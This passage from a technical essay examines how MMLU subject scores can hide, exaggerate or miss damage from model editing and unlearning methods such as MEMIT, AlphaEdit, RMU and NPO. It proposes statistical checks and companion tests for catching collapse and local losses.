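Most real results combine a general loss with a loss specific to some subjects. After editing with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-8B lost 9.5 points in health and 3.3 points elsewhere, so about 6 points of the health loss seem specific to medicine.

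Sorting subjects by points lost can make a collapse look like a local loss. A model that falls to guessing loses 65 points in a subject where it had scored 90%, but only 10 where it had scored 35%. The largest losses are therefore in the model's best subjects, whatever the edits were about. The collapse is clear from the scores after the edits, which all lie near 25%.

A model that always answers "B" scores whatever share of a subject's questions has "B" as the right answer, which needn't be 25%. Two of the six MEMIT settings ended with identical scores of 22.8% in health and 25.8% elsewhere, perhaps because both models gave the same letter for every question.

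The overall average gave poor warning of collapse. After 20 MEMIT edits the model still had 90% of its original score, easily enough to pass a rule requiring 75%, but after 50 edits it had lost all of it. The health score gave better warning here, but a large loss in one area doesn't always lead to collapse. Qwen-7B lost 28.3 points in health with AlphaEdit and still scored between 57% and 81% in the four official groups.

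The same number of edits can also leave a model at different stages of damage. Across the six settings, 20 MEMIT edits lowered the health score by 18.0 to 36.3 points and the score on other subjects by 3.4 to 12.4 points. In the worst case, the health score had already fallen to 27.4%, close to guessing, while the score on the other subjects was 48.1%.

### Small changes, and totals that don't add up

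With AlphaEdit, 20 edits changed LLaMA-3B's health score by +0.4, +0.2, −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.6 points in the six settings. On 1,640 questions, a change of 0.4 points is about seven answers. If 10% of the answers changed, the standard error is 0.8 points, so an undamaged model would stay within about 1.5 points of its old score 95% of the time. The gain of 0.4 points is therefore not evidence that the edits improved the model's medical knowledge. The loss of 1.6 points is weak evidence of damage, because it is just outside that range and is the largest of six changes.

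After 50 edits, the health score fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points, and most of these drops are too large to be chance. The smallest drop came from editing in bare answers, while every longer text lowered the score by at least 2.7 points. Short edits are not reliably safer, though, because under MEMIT bare answers lowered the health score more after 20 edits than four of the five longer forms did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the editing method matters much more than the form or length of the text, and their results support this.

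Some of these small changes can't be right. After 20 AlphaEdit edits with bare answers, health rose by 0.4 points to 64.1% and the other subjects rose by 0.3 to 60.8%, yet the overall score fell by 0.3 to 60.4%. An overall average has to lie between the averages of its two parts, whether it weights questions or subjects equally.

The same problem occurs in eight of the 24 results for edited models in that comparison. The overall score falls outside the range by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and rounding can explain only the smallest gaps. Even for the unedited model, combining the two parts gives about 60.9% instead of the reported 60.7%. These mismatches could arise because the total weights subjects equally while the parts weight questions equally, or because some figures come from separate runs.

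This makes little difference to an 18-point loss in health, but it means changes of less than about a point in these results can't support any conclusion. Readers can run the same check in a minute, without access to the model, on any paper that reports a total and its parts.

### Does editing damage all abilities equally?

An earlier study seems to contradict the pattern in MedEditBench. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that editing affects a model's different abilities roughly equally. They made sequential edits to Llama2-7B and several other models, using methods including ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT. They then compared scores on whole benchmarks, with MMLU and BBH for knowledge and others for arithmetic, commonsense, reading and safety.

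Most methods left these scores intact for fewer than about 20 edits. KN, which changes individual neurons, ruined the model in fewer than ten edits, while PMET kept the scores intact for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

Li, Liu and colleagues edited facts from ZsRE and CounterFact, two standard collections that cover people, companies, places and many other topics. No MMLU subject is especially close to this mixture, so there is no reason to expect one subject's score to fall more than the others. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, made all their edits in one field that MMLU covers well.

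Scattered edits can also damage a model's knowledge of facts similar to the edited ones, which MMLU doesn't test. In their work on the GEdit method, Liu and colleagues describe how CounterFact checks for this damage. After an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should still give French as the mother tongue of Léon Blum and other French speakers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 21.6% of such questions correctly before editing and 15.0% after 5,000 edits with GEdit. It lost almost a third of its correct answers, though its MMLU score fell by only four points over 10,000 edits.

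Using an overall average instead of subject scores can also hide where the damage is. On Qwen-7B, the 28.3-point fall in health lowers a subject-weighted MMLU average by about 4 points. If arithmetic or reading scores fell by a similar 4 points, the damage would look uniform.

How even the damage looks across subjects also depends on when it is measured. A collapsed model has lost everything, so the damage is equal by definition. MedEditBench also shows this, since the health subjects were no worse off than the rest after 50 MEMIT edits. A study that follows models through hundreds or thousands of edits will include many collapsed models, which make the damage look more even than it was at the start.

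Whether damage counts as equal across subjects also depends on the scale used to measure it. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, LLaMA-3B had lost 10% of its above-chance accuracy in STEM, 8% in the humanities and 10% in the social sciences, which fits the 2024 finding well. LLaMA-8B had lost 12%, 4% and 9%, so its losses were uneven even outside medicine.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither study shows that closeness to the edits caused the loss in health. Health scores might fall after any edits. Two control runs with the same models and method could settle this, one with 100 edits about law and one with 100 edits to scattered facts. General sensitivity to edits would be the better explanation if health again fell by 9 points, and closeness would be if law fell instead. The health subjects have enough questions for this test, because their minimum detectable loss is about 2.2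 points when 10% of the answers change.

### Collapse after a single edit

A single edit can cause a model to collapse. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this edit, the model could no longer write coherent text and scored close to chance on three standard tasks.

To find out how common this was, Yang and colleagues applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of the model. Testing thousands of copies on full benchmarks would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Most copies were fine, but a few had extremely high perplexity. The 30 worst did badly on every task the researchers then gave them. The edits in ZsRE caused no such failures on GPT-J, so the choice of facts mattered.

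The locality test, the usual check for side effects, can miss such a collapse. It covers facts that the edit should leave unchanged. GPT-2-XL passed it after an edit that changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. But the edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 54.6% on PIQA, a commonsense test where guessing gives 50%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, failed the locality test but left the model with a perplexity of 68 and a PIQA score of 70.8%.

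Yang and colleagues also collected the edits that had caused collapse and applied them in sequence. Almost every combination of method and model they tried collapsed within a few dozen edits. They recommend checking perplexity after each edit for signs of damage. Perplexity suits this purpose well because it takes seconds to compute and closely tracks severe damage. It is unlikely to replace subject scores, since a model that has become worse only at medicine may still predict ordinary sentences almost as well as before.

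### Thousands of edits

Newer methods last much longer, and two papers from 2026 help to explain why older ones fail so abruptly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* traces the failure to a feedback loop in the size of the weights. In its simplest form, edit number $n$ replaces the value $v_{\text{old}}$ stored under a key $k$ with $v_{\text{new}}$, which changes the squared size of the weight matrix as follows:

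$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. New values usually are longer, and the gap widens as the matrix grows, so each edit makes the next one larger and the weights grow roughly exponentially. This would explain how a model can seem only slightly damaged after 20 edits and be useless after 50.

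The remedy is to rescale every new value to a fixed length before writing it. That length comes from a thousand trial edits on the unedited model. The table shows how many CounterFact edits each method had made, with and without rescaling, at the first checkpoint where a combined score for the edited facts, their paraphrases and their neighbours fell to 60 or below.

| Model and method | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
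|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 17,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |

These limits depend heavily on the circumstances. When the hardest edits came first, AlphaEdit's score on Llama 3 had already collapsed after 1,500 edits, to 54.7 instead of 81.8. Rescaling removed almost all of this sensitivity to order. Liu and colleagues, who developed GEdit, also made edits one at a time and found that AlphaEdit had failed completely on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after 2,000 CounterFact edits, half the limit in the table. A limit from one paper therefore may not hold for another model and other facts.

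They also found that AlphaEdit and an extended version of MEMIT broke down on Llama 3 when writing 10,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, but did much better with larger batches. With 200 facts per batch, 10,000 facts need only 50 updates. Anyone reporting a damage check should therefore give the number of updates as well as the number of facts.

MEMIT also collapsed within 50 medical edits on LLaMA-3B, compared with its limit of 400 edits on Llama 3. The smaller model may explain part of the difference. A series of edits to similar facts may also push the weights in similar directions, so that the shifts add up instead of partly cancelling. If so, limits measured on unrelated facts are too optimistic for a hospital that wants to update thousands of facts about drugs.

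The 2026 results don't answer that question, because they come from editing broad collections of facts and measure general ability with total scores. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* relies mainly on tests of language understanding, and GEdit's MMLU scores come from the 200-question sample discussed earlier. Both papers show convincingly that a model can undergo thousands of edits without collapsing, but a local loss might not show up in their total scores.

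## What the scores cannot show about retained ability

A model can keep its score in every MMLU subject but lose abilities that people rely on. It can also lose points on questions even though it retains the knowledge needed to answer them. Both can happen because each question only requires the model to choose the letter of the correct answer from four options it is shown.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

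When Li and colleagues tried older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2%, which left about 60% of its lead over guessing. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. SSD lowered the MMLU score further, to 41.5%, but its model still scored 5.48 on MT-Bench. On MMLU alone, LLMU would look better than SSD, even though the LLMU model could no longer hold a conversation.

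Letter scoring can hide this kind of damage because it compares the four letters only with one another. If $z_A$ is the raw score that the model gives the letter A, then A's share of the probability on the four letters is

$$\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}.$$

When MMLU scoring compares only the four answer letters, subtracting the same amount from all four raw scores doesn't change each letter's share of their combined probability. An update could therefore make all four letters a million times less likely than some meaningless token without changing the MMLU score.

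Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which compared 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On hazardous questions, NPO had lowered the raw scores of all four answer letters to similarly low levels, well below those of the tokens the model wrote. When one of these questions was posed in open-ended form, the model repeated a meaningless fragment.

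NPO and related methods also did much worse than RMU on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, although the two groups were comparable on multiple-choice tests of general ability. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer, had no clear advantage over NPO on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval. MMLU scores were still some sign of the damage from NPO. In the same study's compression experiment, the uncompressed NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model 60%.

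Editing can cause the same split. The table shows how Chen and colleagues' medical edits changed Qwen-7B's scores on four general tests.

| Test | Before | 50 MEMIT edits | 100 MEMIT edits | 100 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 80.4 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 64.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
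| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 |

After 100 MEMIT edits, the model could still choose a sensible ending from a list but could solve almost no arithmetic problems. The length of the answers may explain much of this difference. Suppose that, after the edits, each token has a 96% chance of keeping a solution on track. A 100-token solution then succeeds only $0.96^{100} \approx 1.7\%$ of the time, while choosing a listed ending requires no writing.

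The AlphaEdit column shows the risk of relying on general tests instead. None of the four scores fell by more than 1.5 points, and two rose, but the same number of AlphaEdit edits lowered this model's score on MMLU's health subjects by 28.3 points.

Some general tests can't detect a collapse. After 50 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-3B scored zero on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 49.7 to 51.5. Chen and colleagues describe the output of the collapsed LLaMA models as unreadable.

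### Damage to neighbouring text

Perplexity can reveal damage that a choice between letters conceals. It measures how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. If an update multiplies perplexity by 100, the text's tokens have become 100 times less likely on average. Because the formula averages logarithms, the same increase could come from one token in ten becoming $10^{20}$ times less likely while the rest stay unchanged.

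In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured perplexity on the material the model should forget, adjacent material from the same fields that it should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose after they unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B. The adjacent MMLU questions are the 410 in college biology, virology and computer security. ATU, a method that barely changed this model, serves as a reference.

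| Method | Forget text | Adjacent text | General text | Adjacent MMLU questions right | Full MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 281 | 66.1% |
| RMU | $10^{4}$ | $10^{2}$ | 1.0 | 246 | 64.3% |
| DPO | $10^{31}$ | $10^{28}$ | 1.0 | 266 | 64.5% |
| NPO | $10^{31}$ | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 | 257 | 63.1% |
| Gradient ascent | $10^{72}$ | $10^{70}$ | $10^{3}$ | 115 | 26.9% |

RMU raised perplexity about a hundredfold on adjacent text but left it unchanged on general text, so a check on general text alone would have found no damage. The full MMLU score fell by only two points from its original 66.3%.

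The DPO model could barely predict ordinary documents about biology and computing, yet it correctly answered only 15 fewer of the adjacent MMLU questions than the ATU model did. RMU did far less damage to the prediction of adjacent text but lost more than twice as many correct answers. This may be because DPO affected how the model handles the style of the documents, which MMLU's short exam questions don't share.

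The size of a very large perplexity ratio means little, because perplexity has no upper limit. A high perplexity can also make a usable model look ruined. Doshi and Stickland report that unlearning biology with LLMU raised Zephyr-7B's perplexity on web text from 7.9 to about two billion, even though they had chosen their unlearned models partly for acceptable scores on MMLU and MT-Bench. A very high perplexity is therefore a reason to read some of the model's answers before rejecting it.

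TRIAGE's main measure estimates how strongly the prediction loss on a text depends on each of the model's weights, then compares that pattern before and after unlearning. With DPO, the pattern changed by 17.8% on adjacent text and 7.6% on the target. With RMU, it changed by 6.0% and 7.1%, respectively.

Across the 12 methods, the difference between target and adjacent text on this measure was almost uncorrelated with the same difference in accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou say that the internal measure may detect damage that the questions miss, or internal changes with no practical effect. Noise may also weaken the correlation. The adjacent accuracies are all multiples of 1/40 for biology and 1/20 for computing, so they probably come from only 60 questions, and DPO's loss would be three answers. The evidence supports Ataee and Triantafillou's recommendation to use the measure to pick out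 models that need more testing, but it doesn't support relying on the measure for more than that.

### Harmless questions that mention the forgotten topic

Some questions involve both knowledge a model should forget and knowledge it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test such overlaps. They give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. The question is harmless, but the toxin in Botox can also be used as a biological weapon.

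One part of BLUR combines a question about the forgotten topic with an unrelated, harmless one, such as a question about Euler's theorem. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the baseline model's answer to the harmless question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. For Zephyr-7B with hazardous knowledge unlearned by gradient ascent, the overlap was 23% when the harmless question was asked alone and 6% when the two were combined. With SCRUB, the overlap fell from 33% to 10%.

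These drops probably overstate the damage. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the baseline model's answers change when it gets both questions at once. In their published example, the baseline also explained Euler's theorem quite differently when that question came second. Running the baseline on the combined questions would show how much of the drop comes from unlearning.

The other part of BLUR replaces a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget texts, so an abstract algebra question might offer three numbers and the name of a viral enzyme. This should make the question easier, if anything. The replacement changed scores by less than a point for models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, but lowered the RMU model's score from 61.0% to 49.7%. A single term may be enough to disrupt the RMU model's activations for the whole question.

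RMU's ordinary MMLU score therefore holds only if nothing in the prompt resembles the forgotten topic. A doctor who mentions a virus early in a long conversation could get worse answers about everything that follows. *RA$^2$* (2026), which introduces a method for protecting knowledge close to the target, partly supports this. When material from WMDP came before an MMLU question, the RMU model's written answers scored 28 out of 100 for overlap with the original model's, compared with 44 for the new method. On another set of MMLU questions, both scored 49.

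Testers can apply this idea by putting terms from the forget set into the wrong answer options of far-subject questions, then running both the baseline and the modified model again. This takes no longer than an ordinary MMLU run.

### Lost points without lost knowledge

A falling score can also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), a model scored 0.000 on MMLU after gradient ascent. That is far below guessing, so the model had almost certainly stopped producing answer letters the scoring program could read. The score can't show whether it had also lost its knowledge. The best method in that comparison scored 26%, which is no better than guessing and so is poor evidence that the method preserved any knowledge.

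When a model writes its answers, its score is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those. For WMDP, Doshi and Stickland report both the overall score and the accuracy on answered questions, so readers can calculate the share answered.

| Model and method | Questions | Baseline score | Score after | Share answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | Cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% |
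| Zephyr, LLMU | Biosecurity | 66.3% | 18.5% | 27% | 68.9% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Biosecurity | 66.3% | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% |
| Llama, RMU | Biosecurity | 71.0% | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |

LLMU mostly stopped the models from answering. RMU did that too, but it also made the remaining answers much less accurate. The first row is weak evidence because it covers only about 39 questions, 2% of the cybersecurity set, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The models may have answered the questions they found easiest, so the fair comparison is with the baseline's accuracy on the same questions.

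All of these questions cover knowledge that the models were supposed to lose, but the same calculation works for MMLU. Prompt wording matters for MMLU too. Doshi and Stickland left out the subject's name because including it made the models more likely to refuse.

A third cause is a new bias toward one answer letter. In the TRIAGE results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained with gradient ascent and the one trained with a variant that adds a retain loss both got exactly 314 of 1,273 biosecurity questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions right. Two damaged models are unlikely to match this exactly by chance, so both probably answered every question with the same letter.

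Four checks help to separate these causes. The tester should run each of them on the baseline model as well.

1. **Count the letters.** If the baseline chose A for 26 of 100 questions and the modified model chooses it for 56, at least 30 answers have moved to A for reasons that may have nothing to do with the subject.
2. **Rotate the options.** Ask each question four times, so that the right answer appears once under each letter. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25%. Random guessing would get all four versions right only 0.4% of the time, so four correct answers are good evidence of knowledge.
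3. **Add up the probability on the four letters.** If the total falls from 98% to 2% and the letter score holds, the model can still rank the options but would no longer write a letter.
4. **Ask the lost questions in another form.** Reword them, or remove the options and let the model write a short answer. Questions that begin "Which of the following" have to be left out or rewritten, and Hu and colleagues filtered them out when they turned WMDP into open questions.

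To grade open-ended answers, Fan and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one, and put two examples of the expected format in the prompt. Across three judges, the original model scored 62% to 72% on the hazardous questions, the RMU model 12% to 17%, and the NPO model 1% to 2%. The choice of judge changed the scores by up to ten points but did not change the models' ranking.

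If the model fails a question in every form, lost knowledge is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because unlearned knowledge can sometimes reappear.

### What MMLU never asks

MMLU, which dates from 2020, consists of short questions in English and has no tasks that take hundreds of steps. On such tasks, small errors add up. If a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 99.9% to 99%, its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake falls from 82% to 13%. A drop of 0.9 percentage points would be easy to miss on any MMLU subject. MMLU also doesn't test tool use, where a misplaced bracket in a command can matter more than a forgotten fact.

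Damage may also differ between languages. In the earlier example of the French and Italian capitals, the damage hardly affected languages with other alphabets. An English test may therefore overstate the damage for some users, and it would miss any damage confined to another language.

People often edit a model to bring it up to date, so recent facts matter most for model editing. The facts closest to these edits, such as other recent appointments or drug approvals, are probably too new to appear in MMLU.

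MMLU also does not test how a model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. One experimenter gave such requests to several unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The original model refused 98% of them, while a version trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology refused none. A company could make its model less safe in this way while trying to make it safer, and no MMLU subject score would reveal the change.

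### Models that are too weak or too strong for the test

MMLU scores cannot show lost ability when a model was already scoring near chance before unlearning. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), GPT-2 Large scored 23% on MMLU before unlearning and 25% after gradient ascent, while its score on ARC-Easy, a school science test, fell from 46% to 24%.

Many MMLU questions are so easy for strong models that a damaged model can still answer them correctly. If an update lowers the probability of the right letter from 99.9% to 60%, the model still picks that letter and its score doesn't change. The average probability of the right letter would show the drop.

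An unchanged score also means little if the update didn't work. In the TRIAGE experiments, Qwen3-32B scored 80.8% on MMLU before unlearning and 81.8% after RMU. Its score on the hazardous biology questions also rose, from 81.5% to 83.0%, so RMU had not removed anything.

MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, helps to some extent. It offers up to ten options, so guessing is less rewarding. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ options, its expected score is

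$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a ten-point loss of knowledge lowers its score by 7.5 points with MMLU's four options and by 9 points with MMLU-Pro's ten. But MMLU-Pro still only tests whether a model can choose the right answer from a list. It also sorts its questions into broad fields such as biology and health, with no separate subjects for virology or computer security, so it can't replace MMLU's subject scores after a biosecurity unlearning run. The strongest models now do very well on MMLU-Pro too, so for them, asking MMLU's questions without the options may be the better way to make the test harder.

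### Why MMLU is still worth running

MMLU is still worth running despite these limits. With letter scoring, the test is quick because the model processes each question only once and generates no text. By comparison, a TRIAGE evaluation takes two to three hours for each of the smaller models and nine to ten for Qwen3-32B. MMLU's breadth and the many published scores are also useful.

MMLU is particularly good at catching severe damage. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tests an extra training step, meant to make forgotten knowledge harder to relearn, on top of 14 unlearning methods. On a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 48.0% before unlearning, adding this step lowered the scores for three methods to between 25.6% and 28.7%. Scores for those three recovered on larger models, but another method's score collapsed only at 3 and 8 billion parameters. A slower test might not have covered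 so many combinations of method and model size. The paper sensibly reports MMLU as "a capability check with named exceptions".

Several papers run tests besides MMLU. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) adds TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and AlpacaEval, which assesses the quality of written responses. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures how repetitive the model's text has become and has a judge compare its responses with the original model's. A win rate near one half means the responses are about as good as the original's. The paper treats any MMLU score at or above the original as a sign that the model has kept its general knowledge. This is reasonable only because the other two measures would catch a model that can still pick correct answers but can no longer write well.

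The table matches each gap to a test that could fill it.

| What MMLU can miss | Companion test |
|---|---|
| Fluent writing and conversation | MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, with the share of empty or repetitive answers |
| Reasoning over many steps | GSM8K, with enough room for complete solutions |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval |
| Recall without options | TriviaQA, or near-subject MMLU questions in open form |
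| Text close to the target | Perplexity on forget, adjacent and general texts |
| Harmless questions that touch the target | BLUR, or MMLU with topic terms among the wrong options |
| Long tasks and tool use | A small set of tasks like those the model will do, each run several times |
| Other languages | Translated questions from the near subjects |
| Recent facts | New questions about events close to the edited facts |
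| Conduct | Harmful requests the model should refuse, mixed with harmless ones it should answer |

Few testers will need every row. A model that only sorts documents doesn't need a conversation test, while a public assistant needs at least one test of writing and one of conduct. Running MMLU first makes sense because a model that collapses on it needs no further testing.

The companion tests also need paired comparisons and margins. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if 20% of the results change between right and wrong, a paired comparison would usually detect a loss of about 3.4 points or more. MT-Bench has only 80 opening questions, so a fall of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance, although LLMU's fall from 7.33 to 1.00 is too large to be chance.
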